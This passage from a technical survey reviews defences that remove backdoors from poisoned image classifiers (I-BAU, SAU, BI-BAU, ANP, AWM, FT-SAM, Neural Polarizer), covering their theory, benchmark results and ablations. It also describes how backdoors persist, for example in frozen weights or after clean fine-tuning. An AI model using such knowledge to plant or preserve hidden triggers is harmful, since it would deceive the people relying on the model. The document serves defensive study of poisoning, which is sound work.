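Zeng and colleagues compare their bound with one for ordinary adversarial training from *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018). The earlier bound has an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of input values. They therefore expect robustness to a shared trigger to carry over to new images better than robustness to separate perturbations of each image. But the two bounds measure perturbations differently. Yin and colleagues limit the change to each value, so a perturbation that changes every value by ε has an ℓ2 norm of ε√d, whereas I-BAU limits the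 ℓ2 norm directly.

The choice of norm is enough to explain the missing factor. In *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) prove a bound for linear models that holds for many norms and allows a different perturbation for each example. When the weights and perturbations both have bounded ℓ2 norms, their bound also has no factor that depends on d. The comparison therefore does not show that sharing one perturbation across images is an advantage.

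The bound for neural networks grows slowly with the number of clean images, n, when n is large, although Zeng and colleagues say that it improves. One of its terms, which limits the weights of the first layer, contains √n. With this included, the powers of n cancel for large n, and the remaining logarithms make the bound grow. The bound also increases with the width of the network, yet the paper presents a smaller gap in wider networks as agreement with the theorem.

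Their measurements are more encouraging than the bound. They repaired a poisoned ResNet-18, a common image network, and measured the gap between its errors on training and test images carrying the real trigger. It was 1.67 percentage points with 500 clean images, 0.71 with 2,500 and 0.35 with 5,000. These are averages over five runs, but all used a single type of trigger.

### The original experiments

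Zeng and colleagues ran their main tests in 2021 on a small version of VGG, an early type of deep image network. They used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. The attacker poisoned 20% of the training images, and the defender had 5,000 clean images from the test set. The CIFAR-10 results for single triggers and the all-to-all attack were:

| Attack | Accuracy before | ASR before | Accuracy after I-BAU | ASR after I-BAU | ASR after Neural Cleanse |
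|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.94% | 98.28% | 83.35% | 12.30% | 8.76% |
| Blended | 84.82% | 99.78% | 82.30% | 12.96% | 33.96% |
| ℓ0 invisible | 85.36% | 100% | 84.08% | 9.54% | 8.78% |
| ℓ2 invisible | 85.26% | 100% | 83.48% | 7.48% | 8.08% |
| Smooth | 85.34% | 99.24% | 83.46% | 18.30% | 46.88% |
| Trojan Square | 84.76% | 99.66% | 83.18% | 9.82% | 8.02% |
| Trojan Watermark | 84.92% | 99.96% | 83.58% | 3.42% | 6.02% |
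| All-to-all | 86.38% | 85.02% | 80.34% | 10.46% | 82.88% |

The two "invisible" attacks use triggers with a small ℓ0 norm (few changed values) or a small ℓ2 norm, and Smooth uses a trigger designed in the frequency domain. I-BAU's advantage is its consistency, as it brought every ASR below 20%, the threshold Zeng and colleagues used for a successful defence. Neural Cleanse was slightly better against three of the single triggers but left an ASR of 33.96% or more for blended, Smooth and all-to-all. I-BAU's weakest result was against Smooth, where Fine-Pruning reduced the ASR to 9.44%, although Fine-Pruning left an ASR above 66% for every other attack in the table.

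The all-to-all result supports the decision to raise the loss on the true label without guessing a target, although accuracy fell by six points. NAD reached a lower ASR of 2.34% but reduced accuracy to 75.70%.

On GTSRB, ASRs were between 0.04% and 5.11% after 100 rounds of I-BAU, and accuracy was at least 97.75%. Accuracy often rose above its starting level, probably because the 5,000 clean images were additional training data. NAD's accuracy was below 50% for every attack. One reason is that its standard preprocessing randomly flips images, which can change the meaning of a traffic sign.

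In a harder test, the attacker planted seven triggers, each with its own target label. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU took more than 200 rounds to reduce the average ASR from 98.37% to 12.96%, and accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%. NAD reduced the ASR slightly further, to 10.93%, with almost the same accuracy. Neural Cleanse found no triggers, since seven of the ten labels were targets. On GTSRB, I-BAU left an average ASR of 4.18% and an accuracy of 99.09%.

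Zeng and colleagues also tested defenses against the Trojan Watermark attack on CIFAR-10 with less clean data. With 500 images, I-BAU reached an ASR of 5.20% and an accuracy of 80.07%. With 100, it cut ASR to 4.00%, though accuracy fell to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse, also with 100 images, left ASR at 99.92%, while DeepInspect reached 1.12% but lowered accuracy to 69.51%. I-BAU can therefore work with very little data, but Trojan Watermark was also the trigger it removed most thoroughly in the main CIFAR-10 tests. Its performance with 100 images against Smooth or an all-to-all attack is unknown.

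None of these tests isolates the effect of the hypergradient. In 20 runs on a BadNets model, ASR fell faster and more smoothly with I-BAU than with simple alternation, often after a single round. But I-BAU also replaced the older search with gradient ascent on the average loss, and that alone could account for much of the improvement. Isolating the hypergradient would require running the same search but updating the model with only the direct gradient, and Zeng and colleagues do not report such a test.

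### Choosing when to stop

I-BAU tends to lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so its results depend on when it stops. In the main comparison, Zeng and colleagues reported each CIFAR-10 result at the point where I-BAU's accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective baseline. Against BadNets, for example, that baseline was TABOR. This is a reasonable way to compare methods at similar clean accuracy, but identifying the most effective baseline requires measuring ASR, which a defender cannot do.

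The defender therefore has to choose the number of rounds in advance, and the published settings vary widely. An example in the official code, reds-lab's *I-BAU*, uses 3 rounds. The public benchmark's version, BackdoorBench's *defense.i_bau*, runs at most 10 by default and measures ASR only after the repair has finished. The GTSRB results used 100 rounds, and the seven-trigger model needed more than 200 on CIFAR-10. Removing a single trigger usually takes one round, but a defender who stopped after 3 or 10 for that reason would have left some of those seven backdoors working. Zeng and colleagues also found that the same experiments took more rounds on two other models of graphics card.

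The reported speeds depend on the same missing information, because they measure the time until ASR fell below 20%, which a defender could not observe. By this measure, I-BAU took an average of 6.82 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.84 seconds on GTSRB, while Neural Cleanse took 384.92 and 1,864.96 seconds. According to the paper's abstract, I-BAU is more than 13 times faster than the most efficient baseline, but the paper's timings give smaller ratios, about 6.6 against Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10 and about 10 against NAD on GTSRB. I-BAU is still fast enough that a defender could run many extra rounds, and the main drawback would be lost accuracy.

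### Triggers that are not added to the image

I-BAU searches for a fixed pattern to add to every image, but Zeng and colleagues also tried it on four CIFAR-10 attacks that do not fit this description:

| Attack | Accuracy before | ASR before | Accuracy after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image replacement | 83.82% | 100% | 82.12% | 0% |
| WaNet | 94.36% | 99.62% | 92.86% | 10.80% |
| Input-aware | 87.28% | 99.20% | 86.46% | 9.58% |
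| Hidden trigger, 20 rounds | 73.41% | 89.00% | 84.58% | 11.10% |
| Hidden trigger, 90 rounds | 73.41% | 89.00% | 84.06% | 0.23% |

The WaNet and input-aware results are the most informative because they show that training against an imperfect stand-in can remove a backdoor, at least from one model for each attack.

The other two attacks are less convincing tests. Whole-image replacement swaps every poisoned image for the same Hello Kitty picture. The ASR can therefore only be 0% or 100%, and the repair only has to change the model's prediction for one image. The hidden-trigger attack disguises its poisoned training images with small computed changes. With its original settings, it reached an ASR of only 18.30%, so Zeng and colleagues raised the limit on those changes from 16 to 50. The stronger attack also reduced the model's normal accuracy, which explains why the repair raised that accuracy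 by about 11 points.

I-BAU's settings also differed between attacks. Its learning rate was 0.1 for whole-image replacement and 0.0001 for WaNet. Both runs dropped the norm limit of 10 and only kept the perturbation's values within the valid pixel range. The WaNet model was a larger network trained by another team, and it may have needed smaller updates regardless of its trigger. A defender could rule out learning rates that ruin clean accuracy, but could not use ASR to choose among the rest.

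## Unlearning adversarial examples shared with the poisoned model

Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces I-BAU's single perturbation with a separate one for each image. To limit the loss of accuracy that separate perturbations usually cause, SAU keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model for comparison and concentrates on perturbed images that the copy and the model being repaired misclassify in the same way.

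### Backdoor risk and adversarial risk

Let h₀(x) be the label that the frozen poisoned model gives to an image x, and h(x) the label from the model under repair. B(x) is the image with the trigger, y is its true label and t is the target label. Wei and colleagues define two risks over the defence images that do not belong to the target class:

- The backdoor risk is the share of these images for which h(B(x)) = t. This is the ASR, measured on the defence data.
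- The adversarial risk is the share for which at least one perturbation δ in a permitted set S gives h(x + δ) ≠ y.

The defender wants a low backdoor risk and few errors on clean images, but computing the backdoor risk requires the trigger and the target label, while computing the adversarial risk does not. Wei and colleagues assume that the change the trigger makes, B(x) − x, lies within the set S of permitted perturbations for every defence image. The change may differ between images, so the assumption allows for sample-specific triggers. Under this assumption, whenever the trigger works on an image, its change is a permitted perturbation that causes an error, so the backdoor risk is never higher than the adversarial risk.

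This bound can be very loose. Wei and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training to repair a model with a blended trigger on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. They report a gap of 96.41 percentage points between the two risks. Since both risks lie between 0% and 100%, the backdoor risk was at most 3.59%, while at least 96.41% of the images still had a harmful perturbation. Training against all those perturbations sharply lowered clean accuracy, and the backdoor risk fluctuated during training.

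### Why a working trigger must fool both models

An adversarial example for the model under repair can affect the frozen model in three ways:

| Kind of example | Label from the frozen poisoned model | Label from the model under repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Wrong | The same wrong label |
| Fools only the model under repair | Correct | Wrong |
| Causes different errors | Wrong | A different wrong label |

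Only shared examples can be triggered images that still work, provided the trigger worked on the image in the first place. The proof is short:

1. Take an image x outside the target class on which the trigger fooled the poisoned model, so h₀(B(x)) = t.
2. Suppose the trigger still works after the repair, so h(B(x)) = t as well.
3. Both models then give the label t, which is not the true label y.
4. By the assumption about S, B(x) equals x + δ for some permitted δ. The triggered image is therefore a shared adversarial example within the permitted set.

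Now define the shared-example risk as the share of images for which some permitted δ gives h(x + δ) = h₀(x + δ) ≠ y. If the poisoned model's ASR is 100%, the proof covers every image outside the target class, and every shared example is also an ordinary adversarial example. This gives the ordering

backdoor risk ≤ shared-example risk ≤ adversarial risk

When the original ASR is below 100%, the trigger fails on some images at first but could begin to work on them during the repair. The frozen model would not give those triggered images the target label, so they would not be shared examples. Wei and colleagues therefore count any adversarial example, shared or not, so that the ordering holds for every starting ASR.

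Suppose there are 100 images outside the target class. The trigger originally worked on 97 of them, and after a partial repair it works on 5. Of the 97, 20 have a shared adversarial example. The 3 images on which the trigger originally failed all have some adversarial example. In total, 60 of the 100 images have an adversarial example. The backdoor risk is then 5%, the middle quantity is 23% (20 + 3 images), and the adversarial risk is 60%.

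The same reasoning works with several triggers and target labels, and with a single perturbation shared by all images. A defender who knows the target label can count only the examples that both models assign to that label, which gives a tighter bound.

### Working without the trigger or the target label

The defender cannot compute the middle quantity exactly without knowing where the trigger originally worked and which images belong to the target class, so SAU makes two approximations.

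It first assumes that the trigger originally worked on every image outside the target class, so it counts only shared examples. The result can be too low by at most 1 minus the original ASR, which is 3 percentage points in the example above. The error could be larger for a weak backdoor, up to 25.58 points for an all-to-all model with an ASR of 74.42%, although SAU still worked well on such models.

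The second approximation includes the target class in the average. A trigger does no harm to these images, but they change the denominator. If the target class makes up a tenth of the defence data, the average over all images is at least nine tenths of the average over the others. Together, the two approximations give

backdoor risk ≤ (N / m) × shared-example risk + (1 − original ASR)

where N is the number of defence images and m is the number outside the target class. With ten equal classes, an original ASR of 97% and a shared-example risk of 2%, the limit is about 5.2%.

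A defender still cannot use this inequality as a guarantee, because it applies only to the defence images and requires the highest possible shared-example risk. A gradient search may miss some shared examples and so underestimate that risk.

### Generating the shared examples

For each image, SAU searches for a perturbation that makes both models wrong while keeping their outputs similar. Let p and p₀ be the class probabilities that the model under repair and the frozen model give to x + δ. The search maximises

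0.01 × ½ [CE(p, y) + CE(p₀, y)] − JS(p, p₀)

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the true label, so the first part rises as both models move away from the correct answer. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If m is now the average of p and p₀, then

JS(p, p₀) = ½ Σ p log(p / m) + ½ Σ p₀ log(p₀ / m)

with the sums running over the classes. It is zero when the models agree exactly and can never exceed log 2, or about 0.693.

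Consider two possible perturbations of a stop sign, with invented probabilities for the classes stop, speed limit and warning:

| Perturbation | Frozen model | Model under repair | Average CE | JS | Search objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 | 2.100 | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| B | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 1.263 | 0.310 | −0.297 |

With A, both models predict "speed limit". With B, the frozen model is right and the model under repair is wrong. The search objective is much higher for A, even though the calculation uses neither the trigger nor the target label.

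### Unlearning them

The second loss penalises the model under repair for agreeing with the frozen model's mistake. Let w = h₀(x + δ) be the frozen model's label for the perturbed image. If w is wrong, the unlearning loss is

−log(1 − p_w)

where p_w is the probability that the model under repair gives to w. If w is correct, the loss is zero.

For perturbation A, w is "speed limit" and p_w is 0.80, so the loss is −log 0.20, or 1.609. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.55 for stop, 0.35 for speed limit and 0.10 for warning, the loss falls to −log 0.65, or 0.431, and the model now classifies the image correctly.

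But the loss would also be 0.431 if the update gave 0.15 to stop, 0.35 to speed limit and 0.50 to warning. The model would then misclassify the stop sign as a warning sign. The loss only penalises agreement with the frozen model's answer. A gradient step raises the other classes' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so here the score for stop would rise three times as much as the score for warning. The true class gains most only if the model already ranks it second. In one test on a VGG19 network, SAU cut the ASR of BadNets to 0.08%, but the model classified only 32.77% of triggered images correctly.

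### The algorithm and its settings

Wei and colleagues gave SAU the usual 5% clean data. The method works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the poisoned model, and freeze one of them.
2. Take a batch of clean images and start a perturbation for each. Run five gradient steps on the search objective. Each step moves every pixel value up or down by 0.2, using only the sign of the gradient, and then trims the total change to at most 0.2.
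3. Update the other copy's weights to lower the sum of two losses, which are cross-entropy on the unperturbed images and the unlearning loss on the perturbed ones.
4. Continue with the next batch. The researchers made 100 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 20 on Tiny ImageNet, which they say was far more than SAU needed.

At the first step, the two copies are identical, so their divergence is zero for every image. The search therefore only raises the cross-entropy, and any perturbation that fools one copy also fools the other. Agreement between the copies starts to affect the search once the updates have made them differ.

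Batch normalisation rescales a network's activations using statistics from the data. A small set of clean and perturbed images can distort these statistics, so the researchers keep them fixed during the repair.

SAU alternates between the search and the update without I-BAU's indirect gradient, so its results support the view that alternation can work if the search is good enough.

### Triggers outside the permitted set

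A limit of 0.2 per value is large compared with the 8/255, or about 0.03, that Wei and colleagues used for conventional adversarial training elsewhere in their experiments. Many triggers still exceed it. For example, a visible patch that turns a black pixel white changes its value by 1, five times the limit. In an earlier version of the paper, Wei and colleagues called their assumption "quite mild" on the grounds that attackers want triggers that people cannot see.

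SAU often works even on triggers that break this assumption. The researchers varied the brightness of a 3 × 3 BadNets patch across five models. The largest change to any value averaged between 0.31 and 0.67, so all five broke the assumption, yet SAU reduced every ASR from above 93% to below 1.6%. The proof cannot explain this, because it relies on the assumption. Wei and colleagues suggest that the shared examples affect the network in much the same way as the trigger. One BadNets comparison supports this explanation. The internal features of a triggered image were 38.75 units from those of a shared example and 80.55 from those of a non-shared one.

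The exact limit on perturbations made little difference on CIFAR-10. SAU's average ASR over seven attacks stayed between 2.40% and 2.71% when the limit was set to 0.1 or applied to the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm instead. On Tiny ImageNet, however, SAU failed against WaNet, whose warp often changes pixel values by more than 0.2. Wei and colleagues also tested a variant that randomly chooses a different kind of perturbation for each batch, including small spatial distortions. In six tests, including the WaNet case where standard SAU failed, this variant left an ASR of at most 0.81%, but accuracy was 0.9 to 3.5 points lower than with standard SAU.

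An attacker who expects SAU could try to make shared examples harder to find by training the poisoned model to resist adversarial perturbations. SAU still reduced the average ASR of three such models from 96.52% to 2.44%. But the attacker trained only against perturbations of up to 8/255, less than a sixth of SAU's limit, so training against larger ones would be a better test.

### What the search and the unlearning loss contribute

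To separate the effects of SAU's search and update steps, Wei and colleagues replaced each with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training. The ordinary search raises the loss of the current model alone, and the ordinary update trains the model to give every perturbed image its true label. They ran each combination for 20 passes on Tiny ImageNet and repeated it five times. The poisoned models started with about 56% accuracy.

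| Search | Update | BadNets accuracy / ASR | Blended accuracy / ASR | LF accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Unlearning loss | 50.60% / 0.27% | 51.47% / 1.02% | 51.31% / 0.72% |
| Shared | Ordinary | 37.21% / 0.30% | 38.35% / 1.77% | 36.68% / 0.17% |
| Ordinary | Unlearning loss | 53.05% / 28.57% | 53.16% / 69.22% | 52.57% / 68.65% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.66% / 2.48% | 46.39% / 38.03% | 46.69% / 13.68% |

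The shared search removes the backdoor, as both combinations that use it leave an ASR below 2%. The unlearning loss preserves accuracy, which is about 14 points higher on average than when the ordinary update is used on the same shared examples. This is probably because the ordinary update trains the model to classify heavily altered images correctly, while the unlearning loss only trains it not to predict one particular class.

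The unlearning loss performs poorly with the ordinary search. Many of the examples that search finds probably fool only the model under repair, and the loss on those is zero. The unlearning loss and the shared search therefore depend on each other. The test does not isolate the divergence term's contribution, because the shared search also adds the frozen model's cross-entropy.

Other measurements fit this account. During ten passes of SAU on three CIFAR-10 models, the shared-example risk fell along with the ASR, while the ordinary adversarial risk stayed high. SAU can therefore remove a backdoor while leaving the model easy to fool with other perturbations.

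### Higher and lower poisoning rates

Wei and colleagues also tested SAU on CIFAR-10 models with 10% to 50% of their training data poisoned. All the models had an ASR above 93% before the repair. Each accuracy cell gives the values before and after:

| Poisoning rate | BadNets accuracy | BadNets ASR after | Blended accuracy | Blended ASR after | LF accuracy | LF ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
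| 10% | 91.82% → 89.05% | 1.53% | 93.69% → 90.96% | 6.14% | 93.01% → 90.32% | 4.18% |
| 20% | 90.17% → 89.27% | 1.17% | 93.00% → 91.02% | 7.99% | 92.60% → 91.33% | 1.90% |
| 30% | 88.32% → 88.49% | 1.72% | 92.78% → 89.49% | 11.58% | 92.01% → 89.65% | 2.02% |
| 40% | 86.16% → 87.30% | 1.72% | 91.64% → 89.64% | 5.36% | 92.03% → 89.09% | 1.94% |
| 50% | 83.61% → 86.93% | 2.31% | 91.26% → 88.92% | 4.63% | 90.91% → 89.02% | 1.77% |

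The ASR after repair does not rise steadily as the poisoning rate increases. But low rates may be harder, as they were for fine-tuning in Min and colleagues' experiments. SAU also did well at low rates, leaving an ASR of at most 3.63% for four attacks at 1% poisoning and at most 4.60% for three attacks at 0.5%. In one of the 0.5% tests, however, accuracy fell from 93.73% to 82.63% on a BadNets model.

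Xu and colleagues suggest that SAU seems to bring models towards a particular accuracy level, raising those that start below it and lowering those that start above it. When they applied SAU to four groups of their nearly clean CIFAR-10 models, the groups' accuracies differed by up to 3.07 points beforehand but by less than one point afterwards. This could explain why the heavily poisoned BadNets models became more accurate, and it is a simpler explanation than the idea that removing the backdoor repaired damage done by the poison. In their BadNets tests, SAU reduced the accuracy of the nearly clean models more than that of the poisoned ones, so removing a backdoor cannot be the only cause of the loss.

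### Keeping the subject of the image recognisable

SAU's search, like I-BAU's, can find perturbations unrelated to the backdoor. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues argued that the best examples are ones that fool the poisoned model but that a clean model would still classify correctly. SAU checks only whether examples fool both the poisoned model and the model being repaired.

The defender has no clean model, so Zhu and colleagues' method, BI-BAU, uses the model under repair as an estimate of one. It searches for images that the poisoned model misclassifies but the model under repair still classifies correctly. This is nearly the reverse of SAU, which searches for images that both models misclassify. BI-BAU then trains the model under repair on these images with their true labels, and extra terms in the loss protect the weights that matter most for clean images.

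Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet-18 networks with eight CIFAR-10 attacks and 5% clean data. SAU left an average ASR of 9.96% and lowered average accuracy from 89.91% to 83.82%. The version of BI-BAU that does not need the target label left an average ASR of 1.41% and an average accuracy of 85.60%. SAU did better in its original CIFAR-10 tests, averaging an ASR of 2.51% and an accuracy of 90.41% over seven attacks. The later tests used a different network and a partly different set of attacks, including two clean-label attacks that were among the hardest for SAU.

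## Searching for the worst case in weights and internal features

I-BAU, SAU and BI-BAU all search for a harmful change to the image, so they depend on how well that change stands in for the trigger. A defender can instead disturb the network itself, or let the repair adjust only a small part of it. Four methods take one or both of these routes:

| Method | What the search varies | What the repair adjusts | What is left at the end |
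|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) | The weights and bias of every neuron | One mask value per neuron | The original network without some neurons |
| Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM) | One perturbation shared by all images | One mask value per weight | The original network with some weights scaled down |
| FT-SAM | All weights, within a set distance | All weights | A network of the same shape with new weights |
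| Neural Polarizer | A separate perturbation for each image | One inserted layer | The unchanged poisoned network plus that layer |

The first three searches maximise the loss on the true label. Neural Polarizer's search minimises the loss on a guessed target label.

### Pruning the neurons that react most

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found that small changes to a backdoored network's neurons can make it output the target label without any trigger. Suppose a backdoor neuron receives a signal of 1 from a clean image and has a bias of −1.2. Its output is max(0, 1 − 1.2) = 0. If its weights grow by 40% and its bias shrinks by 40% to −0.72, its output becomes 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68, which pushes the network towards the target label.

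ANP looks for such neurons by solving

min over m ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ of α L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ ∈ [−ε, ε]ⁿ of L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b)

Here n is the number of neurons, w and b are their weights and biases, and L is the average loss on the defence data. Each neuron has one mask value in m, one relative change to its weights in δ, and one relative change to its bias in ξ. The symbol ⊙ multiplies everything that belongs to a neuron by that neuron's value. Wu and Wang set the limit ε to 0.4 and the trade-off α to 0.2. The method works as follows:

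1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. For each batch of clean images, start from random perturbations and take one gradient step that raises the loss.
3. Adjust the masks to lower the combined loss, and keep them between 0 and 1.
4. After 2,000 updates, delete every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and return the others to full strength.

The random start helps because a dormant neuron has no gradient. Some random perturbations activate the neuron, and the gradient step can then push it further. In networks with batch normalisation, which can cancel changes to the weights, ANP perturbs and masks the scale and shift of the normalisation layer instead.

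In this example, a layer has three neurons with invented sensitivities. Neuron A serves the normal task, B carries only the backdoor, and C serves both. Each slope below is the rate at which a loss rises as the neuron's mask increases, so a positive slope means a smaller mask would lower that loss. The combined slope is 0.2 times the clean slope plus 0.8 times the perturbed slope, and each update subtracts 0.2 times the combined slope from the mask.

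| Neuron | Slope of clean loss | Slope of perturbed loss | Combined slope | Mask after six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (normal) | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 1.00 |
| B (backdoor) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| C (shared) | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.76 |

ANP would now delete B and restore C to full strength. But if the slopes stayed the same, C's mask would fall below 0.2 at the 21st update, and ANP would delete C as well. With α = 0.5, C's combined slope would be −0.1 and its mask would stay at 1. In a real network the slopes change as the masks do, but whether ANP deletes a shared neuron still depends on these settings.

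Wu and Wang tested ANP on ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, which have 4,810 neurons and about 11 million weights. With 500 clean images, the average ASR over five runs was below 1% for five of six attacks and 3.98% for the label-consistent attack. Accuracy fell by 1.47 points on average. With 50 images, ASR was between 0.23% and 5.70%, and accuracy fell from about 94% to between 85.66% and 89.54%.

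This result depends on the perturbations. When Wu and Wang optimised the masks for clean accuracy alone, no mask came close to zero. Pruning more than 5% of the neurons in order of mask size still removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell sharply because the masks had not separated backdoor neurons from useful ones.

A more thorough search does not always help, however. Wu and Wang varied the number of gradient steps against a blended trigger:

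| Search steps | Neurons pruned, ε = 0.1 | ASR, ε = 0.1 | Neurons pruned, ε = 0.4 | ASR, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 65.19% | 233 | 0.46% |
| 2 | 188 | 13.40% | 239 | 1.30% |
| 5 | 235 | 1.06% | 281 | 5.30% |
| 10 | 259 | 0.90% | 296 | 31.34% |

At the larger limit, searching for ten steps led ANP to prune more neurons but left far more of the backdoor in place. Wu and Wang explain that a strong search makes too many neurons look suspicious. ANP therefore needs a search just strong enough to disturb the backdoor neurons before the rest, rather than an accurate solution to the inner problem.

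### Soft masks for very small data sets

ANP becomes unreliable when clean data are scarce or the network is small. In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, Chai and Chen (2022) perturbed the neurons of a BadNets model using different amounts of clean data. The perturbed model mostly predicted the target label when they used many images, but with only ten, its predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes, so the perturbation no longer revealed the backdoor. The perturbation also gave a weak signal of the backdoor in a small VGG network, where deleting one neuron in a normalisation layer removes a whole channel.

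AWM makes two changes. It gives every weight its own mask, which can keep any value between 0 and 1, and it replaces the weight perturbation with an estimated trigger:

min over m ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ of α L(x; m⊙θ) + β max over ‖Δ‖₁ ≤ τ of L(x + Δ; m⊙θ) + γ‖m‖₁

θ contains the network's d weights, and L is again the average loss with the correct labels. The inner problem resembles I-BAU's, since Δ is the same for every image, but it limits the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The repair can weaken or delete a weight but cannot enlarge it or reverse its sign. The last term encourages small masks. Its default coefficient, γ = 10⁻⁷, looks negligible, but with 11 million masks at 1 the term starts at about 1.1. (The algorithm printed in the paper reverses the signs of both updates, so an implementation should follow the formula.)

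Chai and Chen added these changes one at a time, using ten CIFAR-10 images, one per class. Each cell gives accuracy and then ASR:

| Trigger | ANP | ANP with soft weight masks | Soft masks with estimated trigger | Full AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 53.26% / 34.38% | 73.34% / 10.16% | 80.38% / 10.41% | 76.46% / 8.98% |
| Trojan Watermark | 50.42% / 35.50% | 61.64% / 17.88% | 75.66% / 7.54% | 74.28% / 8.66% |
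| ℓ2 invisible | 67.08% / 76.16% | 60.36% / 12.20% | 66.78% / 15.80% | 76.60% / 10.64% |

They regard an ASR near 10% as a complete repair, because a clean model assigns about a tenth of all images to each of ten classes. By that standard, the soft masks account for most of the backdoor removal, and the estimated trigger mainly preserves accuracy. Full AWM still loses between 11 and 14 points of accuracy on these three models.

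The value of the final penalty is unclear. The paper also removes it in a second ablation, apparently leaving the same method as in the fourth column, but there the accuracy on BadNets is 66.32% instead of 80.38%. With one image per class, the choice of images could easily cause a gap of that size. AWM also failed in some tests with more data, including one on the small VGG network with 50 images and the ℓ0 invisible trigger, where it left an ASR of 45.36%.

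### Fine-tuning against the worst nearby weights

FT-SAM, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in their 2023 study of fine-tuning, keeps every neuron and retrains all the weights. It builds on sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The problem is

min over w of max over ‖T⁻¹ε‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

T is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights, so the limit ρ applies to each change relative to the size of its weight. FT-SAM approximates the loss as linear near w, which gives the worst change directly:

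ε = ρ T²g / ‖Tg‖₂

where g is the gradient of the loss at w. It then computes a second gradient at w + ε and uses it to update the original w. For example, take two weights of 4 and 1 that both have a gradient of 0.5, and let ρ = 0.1. The changes are about 0.388 and 0.024, so the larger weight moves 16 times as far.

FT-SAM targets large weights because Zhu and colleagues found that neurons with large weight norms tended to respond most to the trigger. It reduced those norms overall and changed the largest ones most. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, FT-SAM lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to at most 4.64% across ten attacks, and accuracy stayed between 88.31% and 93.12%. After ordinary fine-tuning with the same images, the ASR was still 87.98% for the blended trigger and 98.87% for LF.

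With even fewer images, a repair that is free to change every weight can greatly reduce accuracy. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (2024) compared several repairs using two samples per class. On a BadNets model, FT-SAM cut ASR to 6.56% but lowered accuracy from 90.55% to 56.05%. ANP kept accuracy at 83.87% but left an ASR of 15.16%, with a standard deviation of more than 22 points.

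ANP and FT-SAM also work well together. Zhu and colleagues took networks that ANP had already pruned and trained them further on 5% clean data. For the LF attack, ANP alone left an ASR of 26.38%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 63.33%, while FT-SAM lowered it to 4.00%. Clean training after pruning can therefore partly restore a backdoor, which is a risk for any method that prunes first and recovers accuracy afterwards.

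### Training one layer in a frozen network

*Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei et al., 2023) freezes the original weights and inserts one new layer near the end of the network. The layer is a 1 × 1 convolution followed by batch normalisation. The convolution makes each new channel a weighted sum of the old ones at each position in the image, so with 512 channels it has 262,144 weights. The layer initially passes its input through unchanged, and training should make it filter out trigger features.

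For each clean image x with label y, the method takes the most probable wrong class y′ as its guess at the target label. It then finds the perturbation δ*, with an ℓ2 norm of at most 3 on CIFAR-10, that makes the network most likely to predict y′. If p_k(x) is the probability of class k, training the layer minimises the average of

−log p_y(x) − 0.4 log(1 − p_y′(x + δ*)) − 0.4 [log p_y(x + δ*) + log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x + δ*))]

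The first term preserves normal accuracy. The second has the same form as SAU's unlearning loss and discourages the guessed label. The bracketed terms reward the true label and penalise the strongest wrong one.

The ablation suggests that different triggers need different terms. When Zhu and colleagues trained the layer on unperturbed images alone, ASR was 1.18% for BadNets but 99.63% for blended and 95.90% for LF. Adding only the term against the guessed label reduced ASR to 0.80% for LF but only to 98.32% for blended. With all the terms, ASR was below 0.5% for both, but accuracy fell by two to three points.

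The targeted search also lowers ASR. Against LF, the full method left an ASR of 0.21%, compared with 17.24% when each image had its own untargeted perturbation. With one untargeted perturbation shared by all images, as in I-BAU, ASR was 75.42% and accuracy was also lower. This result may not apply to I-BAU itself, which can adjust the whole network, but adjusting a single layer seems to require more specific examples.

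Neural Polarizer trains few weights, which helps when data are scarce. With 50 clean images, it left ASRs of 0.20% for BadNets, 8.97% for SSBA and 10.83% for LF, with accuracy between 86.91% and 89.48%. In the same tests, I-BAU left ASRs above 98% for SSBA and LF. But Neural Polarizer leaves the backdoor in the frozen weights, so removing the inserted layer restores the poisoned model.

*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) extends the method by passing the poisoned model's prediction to the inserted layer, so the filtering can vary with the predicted class.

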